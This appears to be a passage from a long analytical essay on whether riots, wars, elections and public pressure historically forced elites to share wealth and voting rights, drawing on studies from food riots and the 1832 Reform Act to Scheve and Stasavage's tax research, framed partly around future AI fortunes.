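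John Bohstedt puts less weight on shared beliefs and more on what rioters could expect to gain. In *Food riots and the politics of provisions in world history* (2014), he writes that if hunger and outrage were enough, "world history would consist mostly of food riots". Rioters also needed ties strong enough to act together, and they had to believe that the food they won would be worth the risk of punishment. In an earlier book on England and Wales between 1790 and 1810, he found that riots worked best in the smaller towns of Devon, where crowds and magistrates knew one another and had to keep living together. In fast-growing Manchester, where those ties were weaker, the authorities relied more on force. The Roman evidence is similar. *Food Provisioning and Social Control in Ancient Rome* quotes the historian Christophe Badel's view that the city's food rioters were "plebeians from the world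 of the shop", not people on the edge of starvation.

The crowds had far less success against Parliament. In March 1815 Londoners attacked the houses of politicians who supported the Corn Law, which kept out cheap foreign grain and so protected landlords' rents. Parliament brought in troops and passed the law, which stood until 1846. Relief could also disappear. During the shortage of 1795, magistrates in Berkshire tied payments to poor labourers to the price of bread, and other counties adopted similar scales, but Parliament passed a much harsher poor law in 1834.

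Rebels who wanted to change the social order, and not just the price of bread, met a much more violent response. In June 1381 English rebels, angry about a poll tax and serfdom, entered London and killed the chancellor and the treasurer. Richard II, who was fourteen, met them at Mile End and promised to free the serfs, and his clerks began writing out charters of freedom. The next day, at a second meeting, the king's men killed the rebel leader Wat Tyler. In a clear example of the commitment problem, Richard revoked the charters within three weeks, and his judges toured the rebel counties hanging people.

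Serfdom nevertheless withered in England over the following century. Some historians, notably Rodney Hilton, attributed much of this decline to peasant resistance. Others point to the Black Death, which had killed perhaps half the population a generation before the revolt and left landlords competing for workers. A serf who could find a better master elsewhere could bargain without rebelling. The two explanations overlap, because the labor shortage also gave peasants more power to resist.

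In Germany, the rebels of 1525 issued the Twelve Articles, whose demands included an end to serfdom, lower dues and the return of common land. The lords of the south-west negotiated at first, partly because many of the soldiers they might have hired were fighting in Italy. They attacked once enough of these soldiers had returned. At Frankenhausen in May, princes' troops killed thousands of rebels in a day and lost very few men. Estimates of the total dead run as high as 100,000. The historian Günther Franz thought the defeat shut peasants out of political life for nearly three centuries. Peter Blickle later disputed this, pointing to local agreements in which lords reduced burdens and to peasants' later use of the courts. Even on Blickle's account, most lords kept their land and authority.

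### American railways, oil and the income tax

The United States of the late nineteenth century is a closer precedent for AI fortunes, because its richest men owned corporations and did not command armies. Farmers depended on railways that could charge them more than they charged large shippers, and many had debts that became harder to repay as prices fell. They organised and voted. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to regulate railways in 1887 and passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890. In 1892 the new People's Party, or Populists, called for public ownership of the railways and a graduated income tax, and won over a million votes. In 1896 it backed the Democrat William Jennings Bryan for president, who lost.

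Much of what Bryan wanted became law anyway. In *Preparing for AI Counterrevolution*, Solon lists the income tax, the direct election of senators, the Federal Reserve, a stronger antitrust law and the Federal Trade Commission, all in place by 1914. Solon dislikes these reforms and expects AI to provoke a similar movement. He advises the industry to oppose it by organising the roughly 58% of American households that own shares, directly or through funds. Such widespread ownership could make it harder for the public to act as one, since a worker who fears for his job may also have a pension invested in the company that threatens it.

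The early laws were weaker than they looked. Between 1887 and 1905 the Supreme Court heard sixteen cases involving the ICC and decided fifteen for the railways. Congress passed an income tax in 1894, and the Court struck it down the next year. Reformers needed a constitutional amendment to restore it, and the tax of 1913 had a top rate of only 7%. But the amendment gave the government a power to tax large incomes that later Congresses used far more heavily.

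The Standard Oil case shows how a reform can achieve its aim without reducing a fortune. In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the company, which dominated American oil refining, to split into 34 separate firms. John D. Rockefeller had owned about a quarter of the company and received the same share of each new firm. Investors soon valued the new firms at more than they had paid for the original company. His biographer Ron Chernow estimates that Rockefeller's wealth rose from about $300 million in 1911 to $900 million in 1913. The break-up did end one board's control over the industry, which was a large part of what the public had feared.

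The standard account credits these reforms to farmers, small merchants and reforming politicians who overcame the resistance of big business. Gabriel Kolko rejected it in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) and *Railroads and Regulation* (1965). He argued that leading businessmen wanted federal regulation because competition was cutting into their profits and because they preferred one weak national regulator to many hostile states. Railway executives did support a 1903 law against secret discounts, which large customers had been forcing them to give. But they fought the Hepburn Act of 1906, which let the ICC set maximum rates. Albro Martin later argued that the commission held rates so low that it deprived the railways of investment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the railways controlled the commission.

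The creation of the Federal Reserve suggests how both accounts can be partly right. Bankers helped draft the first plan, which would have left them largely in charge. Bryan and his allies in Congress insisted on a board of public appointees and got one. Popular pressure made reform hard to avoid, while businessmen with expertise and access to legislators worked on the details. AI companies that publish their own proposals for taxes and public funds are in a similar position to those businessmen.

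### Huey Long and the laws of 1935

In 1934 Huey Long, a senator from Louisiana, founded the Share Our Wealth movement. He proposed to cap private fortunes and guarantee every family a home and an income. He claimed the movement had more than seven million members, though nobody could check the figure. In 1935 a private poll for the Democratic Party suggested that he might win several million votes as a third-party candidate for president. In June of that year Franklin Roosevelt, who expected to run for re-election in 1936, asked Congress to tax large fortunes.

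The law that followed raised the top rate of income tax from 63% to 79%, but the new rate applied only to income above $5 million a year. Rockefeller's son is generally thought to have been the only person who paid it at first. In *The Limits of Symbolic Reform* (1984), the historian Mark Leff argues that the New Deal's taxes on the rich did more to satisfy public anger than to redistribute wealth. An assassin killed Long in September 1935, so nobody knows what else he might have won. Still, he had influenced Roosevelt without ever coming near the presidency, because he could take voters Roosevelt needed.

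The Social Security Act of the same summer had a longer-lasting effect. Who Built America?'s *Labor Democratizes America, 1935–1939* emphasizes the role of reformers such as Frances Perkins, the secretary of labor, who saw a chance to win the social insurance that an earlier generation had failed to get. The act's old-age pensions have survived for more than ninety years. They were funded by a tax on wages and at first excluded farm and domestic workers, so the wealthy gave up little.

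The National Labor Relations Act, known as the Wagner Act, took some power from owners by requiring employers to bargain with unions their workers had chosen. Most employers opposed it bitterly, so Kolko's argument does not extend easily to this law. Goldfield (1989), in *Worker Insurgency, Radical Organization, and New Deal Labor Legislation*, argues that other scholars had underrated the strikes and radical organisers of the period. About 1.5 million workers struck in 1934, and strikers closed much of San Francisco for several days. Theda Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold, debating Goldfield in *Explaining New Deal Labor Policy*, gave more weight to the state itself, including Senator Robert Wagner's experience on an earlier labour board and the gains liberal Democrats made in the 1934 elections.

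The order of events does not show whether strikes or government action mattered more, because each encouraged the other. A 1933 law had already promised workers the right to organise, and strikes rose sharply after it passed, which encouraged further government action. Eric Blanc has recently argued that the state and electoral politics were central to the upsurge, but Moody's *Worker insurgency and the New Deal* disputes his account. Cases where strikes or legislation failed are more informative. The steel strike of 1919 involved some 350,000 workers and collapsed, with federal troops in one of the main steel towns. The 1933 promise also achieved little where employers ignored it.

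Strike action and electoral pressure combined at Flint, Michigan, in the winter of 1936–37, when workers occupied General Motors plants. Governor Frank Murphy, just elected with union support, sent the National Guard to keep order but would not use it to evict the strikers. The company recognised the union in February, and two months later the Supreme Court upheld the Wagner Act. The strikers were able to keep production stopped only because an elected official refused to send soldiers against them.

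Scholars also disagree about what the workers had won. *Labor and the Political Leadership of New Deal America* describes one group of historians who think Roosevelt's government made rapid union growth possible until a conservative reaction curbed it at the end of the decade. Another group sees the law and the new industrial unions as a means of containing more radical demands. Fraser, in *The 'Labor Question'*, supports part of the second view, observing that as unions came under federal administration, the old movement against monopoly died away and full employment replaced workers' control of industry as the unions' main aim. Congress restricted unions in 1947, but Domhoff dates their period of real success from the late 1930s to the mid-1970s, almost forty years.

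### The people missing from the record

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often pressure works. *Food Riots*, an encyclopedia entry, points out that most poor and hungry people do not riot. Suppose the harvest fails in 100 districts, people riot in ten, and five of those riots bring cheaper bread. A historian who studies the riots will find that half succeeded, but only five of the 100 districts got relief by rioting. Chroniclers had little reason to record what happened in the other ninety, where some people may have received help because magistrates feared a riot and others may have gone hungry without protest.

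The people who wrote these accounts also seldom belonged to the crowds they described. Garnsey and Rathbone note that no contemporary account of Gaius Gracchus's grain law survives, and that the later writers who mention it are openly hostile. Much of what historians know about the rebels of 1381 comes from monks, and much of the rest comes from the courts that punished them. These writers could exaggerate the danger from a mob to justify killing its members, so their accounts may make elites look more frightened than they were.

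Even a well-documented success may relieve only the immediate crisis. In a famine, poor families sell land to buy food, and richer neighbours buy it cheaply. A riot that lowers the price of bread in May can keep a family alive without returning the field it sold in March. Historians who count only the riot's success will miss this transfer of land to richer families. To find it, they need wills, tax registers and land surveys, which clerks compiled in quiet years as well as violent ones.

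## What has reduced wealth concentration over the long run

### How historians measure old fortunes

From the late Middle Ages, clerks in many Italian towns listed what each household owned so that the town could divide taxes among them. The economic historian Guido Alfani and his colleagues have used these registers to estimate property inequality as far back as about 1300. Clerks usually left out households that owned nothing, and much church and noble property was exempt. Historians can still track changes in inequality within one town over several centuries if these gaps stay roughly constant.

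For the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, historians rely heavily on records of what people left when they died. The dead are older than the living, so researchers count each estate as a number of living people, based on the death rate for that age group. If one in fifty people in their early sixties dies in a year, each estate in that group stands for fifty living people. But rich people live longer. If only one in a hundred rich people of that age dies in a year, each of their estates should stand for a hundred, and using fifty misses half of the living rich.

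Wealth taxes produce records of what living people own, but those people have a reason to understate it. The records also end when the tax does, as happened in Sweden in 2007. Where nobody recorded wealth, researchers can estimate it from income, but the result depends on the yield they assume. Dividends of $5,000 imply shares worth $100,000 if shares yield 5%, but $125,000 if they yield 4%.

The definition of wealth can change the results as much as errors do. Waldenström (2021), in *Wealth and History*, calculates that counting rights to state pensions and other social insurance as wealth cuts the richest 1%'s share from 35% to 20% in the United States and from 20% to 10% in Sweden. Adding money hidden in tax havens raises Spain's figure from 20–25% to 25–30%.

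The table uses the conventional definition, which leaves out both. The figures for about 1800 and the French figure for 1910 come from *Wealth Inequality and Democracy* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2017). The rest are rounded from the main published series, which can differ from one another by five points or more.

| Share of private wealth held by the richest 1% | About 1800 | About 1910 | About 1980 | Recent |
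| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 46% | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| United Kingdom | 55% | nearly 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Sweden | 48% | 55% | 20% | 20% |
| United States | 28% (1774) | 45% | 25% | 33% to nearly 40% |

The fall in wealth concentration between 1910 and 1980 is much too large for measurement error to explain. Comparisons between countries are less reliable, because some series count households and others count individuals. The nine-point gap between Britain and France at the start of the nineteenth century is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

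### Plague, war and collapse

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that only violent shocks have greatly reduced inequality. He names four: wars fought by mass armies, revolutions that transform a society, the collapse of states, and deadly plagues. In Japan, the richest 1%'s share of income fell from about 20% in 1938 to about 6% in 1945, as the Second World War brought heavy taxes, controls on rents and dividends, and then bombing. Communist revolutionaries in Russia and China seized land and factories and killed many of the owners. When the western Roman empire collapsed, its great landowners lost the state that had protected their estates, but most other people became poorer too.

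Only revolution closely resembles the threat that is supposed to make the rich share. Plague and state collapse can reduce wealth concentration without anyone demanding it, so they provide little evidence about public pressure.

Alfani's work supports Scheidel's account of the Black Death, which reached Italy in 1347. In the places Alfani has studied, the richest tenth's share of wealth fell by roughly 15 to 20 percentage points and did not recover until the later seventeenth century. As in England, labour became scarce and wages rose. Inheritance customs also divided estates among several heirs, and survivors who inherited more land than they could use sold some of it, often to people who had owned none.

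But a plague in 1630 killed perhaps a third of the people in much of northern Italy and had no comparable effect. Alfani argues that by then rich families had learned to use legal arrangements that kept their estates whole from one generation to the next. The effect of a plague therefore depended partly on inheritance law.

Wealth concentration had been rising in several of these places before the Black Death, and it rose again from about 1450 until 1800, even where the economy stagnated. Alfani and Matteo Di Tullio, in *The Lion's Share* (2019), attribute much of the later rise in the Venetian state to taxes that took proportionately more from the poor. The state spent the money largely on war and on interest to its creditors, who were mostly rich. War in that period made wealth less equal, which is evidence against any theory that war by itself is enough to reduce inequality.

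### Did the top fall or the bottom rise?

Thomas Piketty, whose estimates of American wealth appeared earlier, thinks that capitalism tends to concentrate wealth unless something interrupts it. Suppose a fortune earns 5% a year, its owner spends 1% and the economy grows by 1.5%. The fortune grows by 4% a year, so it doubles relative to the economy in about 28 years. If a tax takes half of the return, the fortune grows by only 1.5% and merely keeps pace. (The numbers are an illustration.)

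In Piketty's account, two world wars, communist revolution and the Depression destroyed much of the property of the European rich and pushed governments into redistribution they would not have considered before 1914. Progressive taxes then stopped the fortunes from growing back. The top rate of American income tax averaged 81% between 1932 and 1980, according to a review of his work in the London Review of Books. Governments later cut these taxes, and Piketty blames the cuts for much of the renewed concentration.

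Waldenström attributes the fall in wealth concentration mainly to ordinary people acquiring wealth. According to the Independent Institute's review of his later book, *Richer and More Equal*, housing and pension funds made up about a quarter of private wealth in the West in 1890. Farmland and businesses, which mostly belonged to the rich, made up the rest. By 2010 housing made up about half and pension funds more than a fifth.

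This could reduce concentration without anyone at the top losing money. Suppose the richest 1% own 60 out of a total of 100. If their wealth stays at 60 while everyone else's grows from 40 to 240, their share falls from 60% to 20%.

The two economists also disagree about how much wealth the wars destroyed. Piketty and his colleague Gabriel Zucman estimated that private wealth in Europe before 1914 equalled six to eight years of national income. Waldenström, using newer series, puts it at about five years. The largest revision is for Britain, from about seven years to four and a half. Jakob Madsen, who revised the British figures, found that the older series included southern Irish wealth but not southern Irish income, and counted some government securities twice. The older series also switched to a different source in 1920, so part of the apparent wartime collapse may never have happened.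 The new figures still show a deep and lasting fall in France and a smaller one in Germany.

This dispute concerns the total amount of wealth. Both men accept that the share of the richest 1% fell steeply, and Waldenström concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of wars and taxes from everything else that changed. In his own chronology, the share of the richest 1% dropped until about 1950 while that of the richest tenth stayed fairly stable, so the gains went largely to people who were already well off rather than to the wider population. Home ownership spread more widely after that, partly as a result of war. The American GI Bill of 1944, for example, guaranteed home loans for veterans.

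Waldenström traces the growth of ordinary people's wealth to the spread of the vote, better schooling and stronger labour rights in the early twentieth century, all of which helped raise earnings. If he is right, public pressure may have reduced wealth concentration slowly and indirectly, through wages that let people buy homes and save for old age.

### Conscripting men and taxing wealth

Scheve and Stasavage have spent more than a decade testing the more direct explanation, that the poor got the vote and used it to tax the rich. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), they argued that scholars had overlooked mass warfare. They extended the argument to inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000 in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, and then to income and inheritance taxes in twenty countries over two centuries in their book *Taxing the Rich* (2016).

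They compare changes in countries that raised mass armies with changes in those that did not. *Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel's review of the book, gives the figures for the First World War. The average top income tax rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920 among countries that mobilised, and from 10% to 17% among the others. Assuming rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount in peacetime, mobilisation added about 52 percentage points. The gap was smaller in the Second World War, partly because rates started higher and partly because countries that stayed out also raised theirs.

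Extending the vote had no comparable effect. Top rates of income and inheritance tax did not rise significantly in the ten years after a country gave all men the vote, and in Britain they did not rise soon after any of the Reform Acts that widened the electorate. In 1900 the average top rate was lower in countries where all men could vote than in countries where they could not. Hemel objects that Scheve and Stasavage did not examine votes for women, which other researchers have linked to progressive economic policies.

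Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion about income tax in a large group of rich countries. She counted a war as mass mobilisation if more than 2% of the population served. In her abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), she credits war and not democracy. She took some of her data from Scheve and Stasavage, so her study is not a fully independent check.

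It is less clear why conscription led to taxes on the rich. Scheve and Stasavage think it gave reformers a better argument, that a state taking young men's lives could fairly tax the rich. They classified speeches about tax fairness in the British Parliament and found that arguments for compensating people for some unfairness by the state rose from under 6% of the total before the war to 62% during it. Hemel points out that this category also includes complaints about war profits and taxes on consumption, so it cannot show how much the draft mattered.

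He suggests that bargaining power explains the taxes at least as well. Armies needed enormous numbers of young men, most of whom were not rich, and people who control something scarce can demand more in return for it. Dorr and Shin (2020) provide some support for this view in *War, inequality, and taxation*. Using data from up to 18 countries, they conclude that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where the elite lacked the economic resources to prevent it. Fairness alone would not explain that pattern, because a conscript's sacrifice is the same whether or not the rich can block a tax.

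If persuasion led to higher taxes on the rich, a peacetime movement could succeed by finding an equally good argument, but if bargaining did, the movement would need to control something as valuable as soldiers. Scheve says in Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs* that he does not expect a return to the postwar tax rates without mass armies.

Neither explanation easily accounts for how long the taxes lasted. The top American rate stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War and fell to 70% as the United States sent more troops to Vietnam. Elections may have protected taxes that war had introduced. In Britain, where few people could vote, Parliament abolished the wartime income tax in 1816, the year after Waterloo. But elections did not always protect such taxes. Congress cut the top American rate from 77% in 1918 to 25% by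 1925.

Scheve and Stasavage also tested whether democracy reduced wealth concentration. They compared the share of wealth held by the richest 1% in eleven countries from 1900 to 2010, in five-year periods, allowing for returns on capital and each country's own trend. Becoming a democracy made no detectable difference, either in the next period or thirty years later. The thirty-year test matters because the effects Waldenström describes, through schooling and wages, would take time to appear.

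The estimate is imprecise, however. Its margin of error includes the possibility that democracy cuts the top share by about one and a half points in five years, which could add up to more than ten points over several decades. (That is rough arithmetic from the study's published figures, not a result it reports.) Controlling for each country's trend may also hide a slow, steady effect. The study doesn't support the claim that democracy equalizes wealth, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

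Land reform is even harder to reconcile with that claim. Using Michael Albertus's data on Latin America since 1930, Scheve and Stasavage calculate that autocracies redistributed about 1% of all land in an average year, compared with 0.38% for democracies. Albertus found that reform depended on a split between rulers and landowners. Autocrats who did not need landowners' support could break up their estates, but landowners in democracies could often resist through parliament and the courts.

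### Peaceful levelling and its limits

Sweden is the best counter-example to Scheidel's argument. It has fought no war since 1814, yet the richest 1%'s share of wealth fell from more than half around 1910 to about a fifth by 1980. The Social Democrats, backed by strong unions, led the government almost continuously from 1932 to 1976. Waldenström emphasises that wealth trends were similar in countries that fought in the world wars and countries that stayed out.

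Scheidel replies that the Second World War affected Sweden too. The country called up a large part of its male population in case Germany attacked, and it raised taxes sharply to pay for this. Events abroad also helped bring about equal suffrage, which Swedish conservatives accepted in late 1918, just after revolution had toppled the German emperor. Still, most of the decline happened in peacetime, under governments that voters could have removed.

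Like Sweden, Switzerland stayed neutral, and Swiss men had been able to vote since 1848, but its wealth concentration declined much less than Sweden's over the century. This suggests that neither peace nor the vote determines how far wealth concentration falls. Sweden had a dominant labour party and a powerful central government, which Switzerland lacked, but comparing two countries cannot establish that this caused the difference.

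Other critics point to Latin America, where income inequality fell in most countries during the 2000s without war or revolution. Governments expanded schooling, raised minimum wages and paid cash benefits to poor families. Scheidel doubts that these gains will last, and the region remains very unequal. His theory is also hard to refute in one respect, because he treats the welfare states of the 1950s and 1960s as consequences of the world wars and so can count levelling decades after the fighting as evidence that violence reduces inequality.

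### Decades of rising inequality

Some economists have proposed that democracies check wealth inequality on their own. In a model by Emmanuel Farhi and Iván Werning, the rich accept a tax on part of their wealth as it grows because they fear losing all of it later. Scheve and Stasavage, according to Hemel, found little evidence that governments in industrialised countries taxed the rich more when wealth inequality rose. In Italy, the rise in wealth inequality that Alfani documents lasted three and a half centuries, although few of the people it hurt could vote.

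France is more informative because it became a lasting republic in 1870, with votes for all men. In 1833 the organiser Albert Laponneraye had promised workers that under a republic only the rich would pay taxes. Yet after twenty years of the republic, the richest 1% owned at least as large a share of wealth as before, and by 1910 their share had reached 60%, well above its level under Napoleon. Forty years of voting, strikes and socialist organising did not reduce that share, though it might have risen further without elections.

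The French parliament finally passed an income tax in July 1914, with a top rate of 2%. In 1920, after a war for which the state had called up some eight million men, a right-wing majority raised it to 50%. Piketty attributes the increase to the cost of the war and to fear of communism after the Russian Revolution, at a time when strikes were spreading in France. The franchise cannot explain the increase, because Frenchmen had the same right to vote in 1920 as in 1910.

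## Statistical tests of whether unrest won the vote

In February 1848 Parisians overthrew their king, and within weeks all Frenchmen had the vote. Denmark's king, Frederik VII, kept his throne. He had followed the news of revolts spreading across Germany and Austria in March 1848 and promised a wider franchise while a restless crowd waited outside his palace. Most Danish men over 30 got the vote a year later.

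Denmark closely fits the threat-of-revolution hypothesis. To test whether fear usually led elites to reform, a study must also include cases where elites feared revolution but conceded nothing, and cases where they reformed without that fear.

The most direct approach is to count strikes in each country and see whether reform followed. Wonik Kim did this in 2007 for 12 western European countries between 1880 and the Second World War, and found that strikes and reforms tended to occur together. But a slump or a weak government could cause both, and a debate about reform can itself prompt protests. Aidt and Jensen (2014) report in *Workers of the World, Unite!* that Kim's correlation does not hold after controlling for lasting differences between countries or for shocks that hit all of them at once.

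### Revolutions in neighbouring countries

Aidt and Jensen measured the threat in each country by revolutions in other countries. News of the revolution in Paris could frighten the Danish king and encourage his opponents, but a quarrel between Danish politicians could not have caused that revolution. A foreign revolution can therefore serve as a natural experiment, because it may change how threatened an elite feels for reasons unconnected with its own country's politics.

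Aidt and Jensen listed 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938. Each lasted at least a month and involved two or more armed groups that controlled important parts of the state and had substantial popular support. The main tests used the 16 largest. For 12 western European countries, they recorded the percentage of men (later, of all adults) who could vote each year. They then estimated how much that percentage rose when a revolution occurred abroad, allowing for income, schooling, urban growth, war and several other influences.

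One extra revolution was associated with a rise of just under two percentage points. In a separate test of when countries passed major reforms, an extra revolution raised the odds of a reform that year by 75%. A country with a 4% chance of reform in an ordinary year would then have a chance of about 7%.

Aidt and Jensen also give a long-run effect of around 30 points, which in their model is the eventual gain from an extra revolution every year. The estimated effect of a single revolution fades by about 7% a year, so roughly one of the two points would remain after a decade.

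Nearby revolutions mattered more than distant ones, as one would expect if elites were judging their own danger. The published estimates imply that a revolution 500 kilometres away was associated with a gain of about 2.4 points, and one 1,500 kilometres away with a gain of about half a point.

The design fails if something other than fear linked foreign revolutions to reform at home. The harvest failures across much of Europe in the mid-1840s could have done so, as could liberal ideas that spread across the same borders as news of revolts. Controlling for each year separately would remove the effect of anything that hit the whole continent at once. But revolutions came in waves, so the year and the country together account for 98% of the variation in the simple count of revolutions and 87% in the count weighted by distance. With so little variation left, the estimate becomes much less certain,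 though it stays positive and the difference between near and distant revolutions remains. Aidt and Jensen also controlled for the number of liberal writers from each country, at home and in exile, which barely changed the result.

They acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that reformers inside the elite may use a revolution abroad to bully their opponents, even if nobody expects a revolt at home. Pressure would still matter in that case, but only where part of the elite already wanted reform.

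The threat had less effect where incomes were more unequal, although Aidt and Jensen had inequality figures for only some of the countries. This agrees with Boix's argument that the rich resist democracy harder when they have more to lose. A legal right to vote did not always bring much power, because many elites kept an upper house that could veto laws, or made people vote in public, where landlords and employers could watch them.

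### The Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

Before 1832 at most 3% of England's population could vote. Old Sarum, a medieval borough with 11 inhabitants, sent two members to Parliament, while Manchester had none of its own. The Reform Act moved seats from decayed boroughs to industrial towns and counties. It also gave the vote to borough householders whose property was worth at least £10 a year and to some better-off tenants in the counties. The electorate grew to between 4% and 6% of the population.

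The act followed the largest rural uprising England had seen in generations. In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began wrecking threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work. They burned haystacks and sent farmers threatening letters signed with the invented name "Captain Swing". The riots spread across southern and eastern England, peaked in November and ended by the following spring, after the government sent in troops.

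In March 1831 the House of Commons approved a reform bill by 302 votes to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, called an election that became a referendum on the bill, and his Whig party won a clear majority. The House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn. Grey resigned in May 1832, and protests and riots broke out in the towns. The king then promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill, and the Lords let it through.

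Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, asked whether people who had seen the Swing riots up close were more likely to back reform in the 1831 election. They located 2,818 riots, counted those within ten kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies, and compared the counts with the share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies. After controlling for how each constituency had voted before, they found that one extra riot was associated with a 0.47 percentage point increase in the reformers' share.

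A constituency with 12 riots nearby would thus have given reformers about 5.2 points more than a constituency with one. The reformers' average share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck call 5.2 points about half of that rise, but it is closer to two-fifths.

Most of the rioting came between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, so it could not have influenced the 1830 result. If riots had simply broken out in places that already leaned towards reform, they should also correlate with that result, but they do not. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away had no detectable effect in 1831.

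The rioting began at Sevenoaks in Kent and seemed to spread along the roads, so Aidt and Franck also used the walking time from Sevenoaks to each constituency to predict how many riots it would have. A voter's opinion of Parliament could not alter the walking time, so this should remove the influence of local politics on where people rioted. The resulting estimates were large enough to account for all of the Whigs' gain.

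The walking-time test is valid only if walking time affected the election solely through the riots. Places near Sevenoaks were also near London and its newspapers, and many of them grew grain. Aidt and Franck controlled for these differences, but Aidt's later work raises further doubts. Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, found that news of the riots travelled through personal and trade contacts, not transport networks, and that local organisers helped the riots spread. The same contacts could have carried arguments for reform. Aidt and Leon (2018), in *Structural factors or contagion?*, found that the type of farming and people's capacity to organise also shaped where riots broke out. These findings make the riots look less accidental than the 2015 study's method requires.

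Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, re-examined the same election and rejected the claims that the riots got the bill through and that fear of revolution drove voters to the Whigs. He objected that Aidt and Franck's larger estimates assume every extra riot had the same effect everywhere. In his online appendix, he divided the country by type of farming and found a clear effect in dairy areas but none in the grain-growing areas, where most of the riots took place. The effect was also much stronger where no sitting member was standing again.

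Saiegh estimates that the riots won reformers between 23 and 30 of England's 489 seats. Moving a seat from one side to the other changes a majority by two votes, so 26 seats would change it by 52. The government's average majority in votes on reform was larger, at 96.5.

Saiegh then counted riots within 50 kilometres instead of ten, in case fear had spread further. This raised the number of seats to 46, worth 92 votes, which would have been almost enough to erase an average majority. His conclusion is less secure by that measure than he suggests, but the bill passed its final Commons vote that September by 109 votes.

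Comparing constituencies cannot show whether the riots frightened the whole political class, because a fear shared by everyone would not appear as a difference between places. It also cannot explain why the king and the Lords gave way in May 1832, by which time the unrest had moved to the towns and middle-class reformers were helping to organise it. In a working paper that preceded their 2015 article, Aidt and Franck found that peaceful petitions and meetings had already influenced how members voted in the March 1831 division, which was decided by one vote, while nearby riots had not.

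The rioters gained almost nothing from the act, whether or not the riots helped to pass it. Farm labourers did not get the vote. The Whig government that passed the act also prosecuted the rioters, and the courts hanged 19 people and sent nearly 500 to Australia.

Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, think the act even made repression easier. Proposals for professional police forces had met strong opposition, but after the Whigs strengthened Parliament's control over government spending and then its independence from the Crown, heavy investment in policing followed almost at once. They think reform reassured taxpayers that it was safe to fund a stronger state. An elite can therefore share power with the people just below it while becoming better able to control everyone else.

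The evidence on the next large extension of the British franchise, in 1867, also conflicts. John Turner and Wenwen Zhan found that London share prices fell in response to the bill. They argued that prices would have risen if investors had believed the bill would prevent a revolution. That reasoning is not conclusive, since investors might have feared revolution and still disliked the prospect of working-class voters.

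### Why restless Russian districts got fewer seats

Tsar Alexander II told Moscow's nobles in 1856 that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. In 1861 he freed more than 20 million privately owned serfs. Three years later the government set up zemstvos, elected local assemblies that could levy taxes and provide schools, roads and medical care. Peasants, landowners and townspeople elected their members separately. Peasants received just under 40% of the seats in the district assemblies overall, but their share varied by district.

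Castañeda Dower and his colleagues found that peasants received a smaller share of seats in districts where unrest had been more frequent in the decade or so before the reform. If unrest won representation, their share should have been larger there. Records of unrest are patchy, and local conditions could have influenced both unrest and seats, so the researchers also predicted unrest from how common serfdom had been in a district and how divided it was by religion, and they found the same pattern.

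The model behind the threat-of-revolution hypothesis can explain this. In the model, peasants who can often threaten revolt will settle for payments, while those who rarely can will accept only a lasting share of power. For the same reason, the model also predicts that well-organised workers win the vote later.

This reasoning also means that the Russian and western European findings could both be right, even though they appear to conflict. Aidt and Jensen measured sudden alarms, whereas the Russian study measured how often a district had unrest over many years.

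But a simpler explanation is that nobles and officials withheld seats from peasants they feared. Later redistribution doesn't favor the model's account, because it did not fit the model's commitment mechanism. The study also assumes that serfdom affected representation only by causing unrest. But the rules tied seats partly to landholding, and nobles who had owned many serfs often held much of the land, so serfdom could have reduced peasants' share of seats even in peaceful districts.

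Emancipation did not calm the countryside either. In *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (2015), Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Tricia Olsen compared former serfs with other Russian peasants, assuming that unrest would have followed a similar course in both groups without the reform. Disturbances among former serfs rose sharply after 1861. Many had expected to receive the land they worked, but local nobles influenced how officials carried out the reform, and peasants often got smaller plots that they had to pay for over decades. The promise of change had also made them think that collective action could win more. An elite that makes a disappointing concession may therefore face more unrest than if it had conceded nothing.

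### Property owners and rulers' mistakes

The people who gained the vote in 1832 owned or rented property, and Ben Ansell and David Samuels think that was typical. In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) they argue that the main demand for democracy came from newly prosperous groups, such as manufacturers and merchants, who worried less about the poor than about a government they did not control seizing or taxing what they had.

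Ansell and Samuels tested this by separating land inequality from income inequality, which other scholars had often combined. In data going back to the nineteenth century, countries were less likely to become democratic when a few families owned most of the land, but more likely to do so when incomes were unequal. Their explanation for the second result is that industrial growth makes incomes less equal at first, because a new class of owners and professionals pulls ahead of everyone else.

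That interpretation holds only if income inequality reflects a rising class outside the ruling elite. Inequality could equally reflect the old elite getting richer, and nineteenth-century income figures are often too rough to distinguish the two. But if Ansell and Samuels are right, many early extensions of the vote are poor evidence that the rich share power when they fear the poor, because they were mostly cases of newly wealthy people winning protection from the old elite.

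Later transitions involved the poor more often. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined each transition to democracy between 1980 and 2000 for signs that poorer groups had mobilised over the distribution of income and that this had helped push the rulers out. In a 2012 article they reported such conflict in just over half of the cases, including many in very unequal countries, where Boix's theory would predict repression. In the rest, rulers left because of splits among themselves, foreign pressure or other reasons. The proportion depends on their judgement of each case, since a crowd may want both cheaper bread and free elections. In a later review of the field, *Democratization During the Third Wave*, they recommend relying less on inequality as an explanation and looking more closely at civil society and people's capacity to act together.

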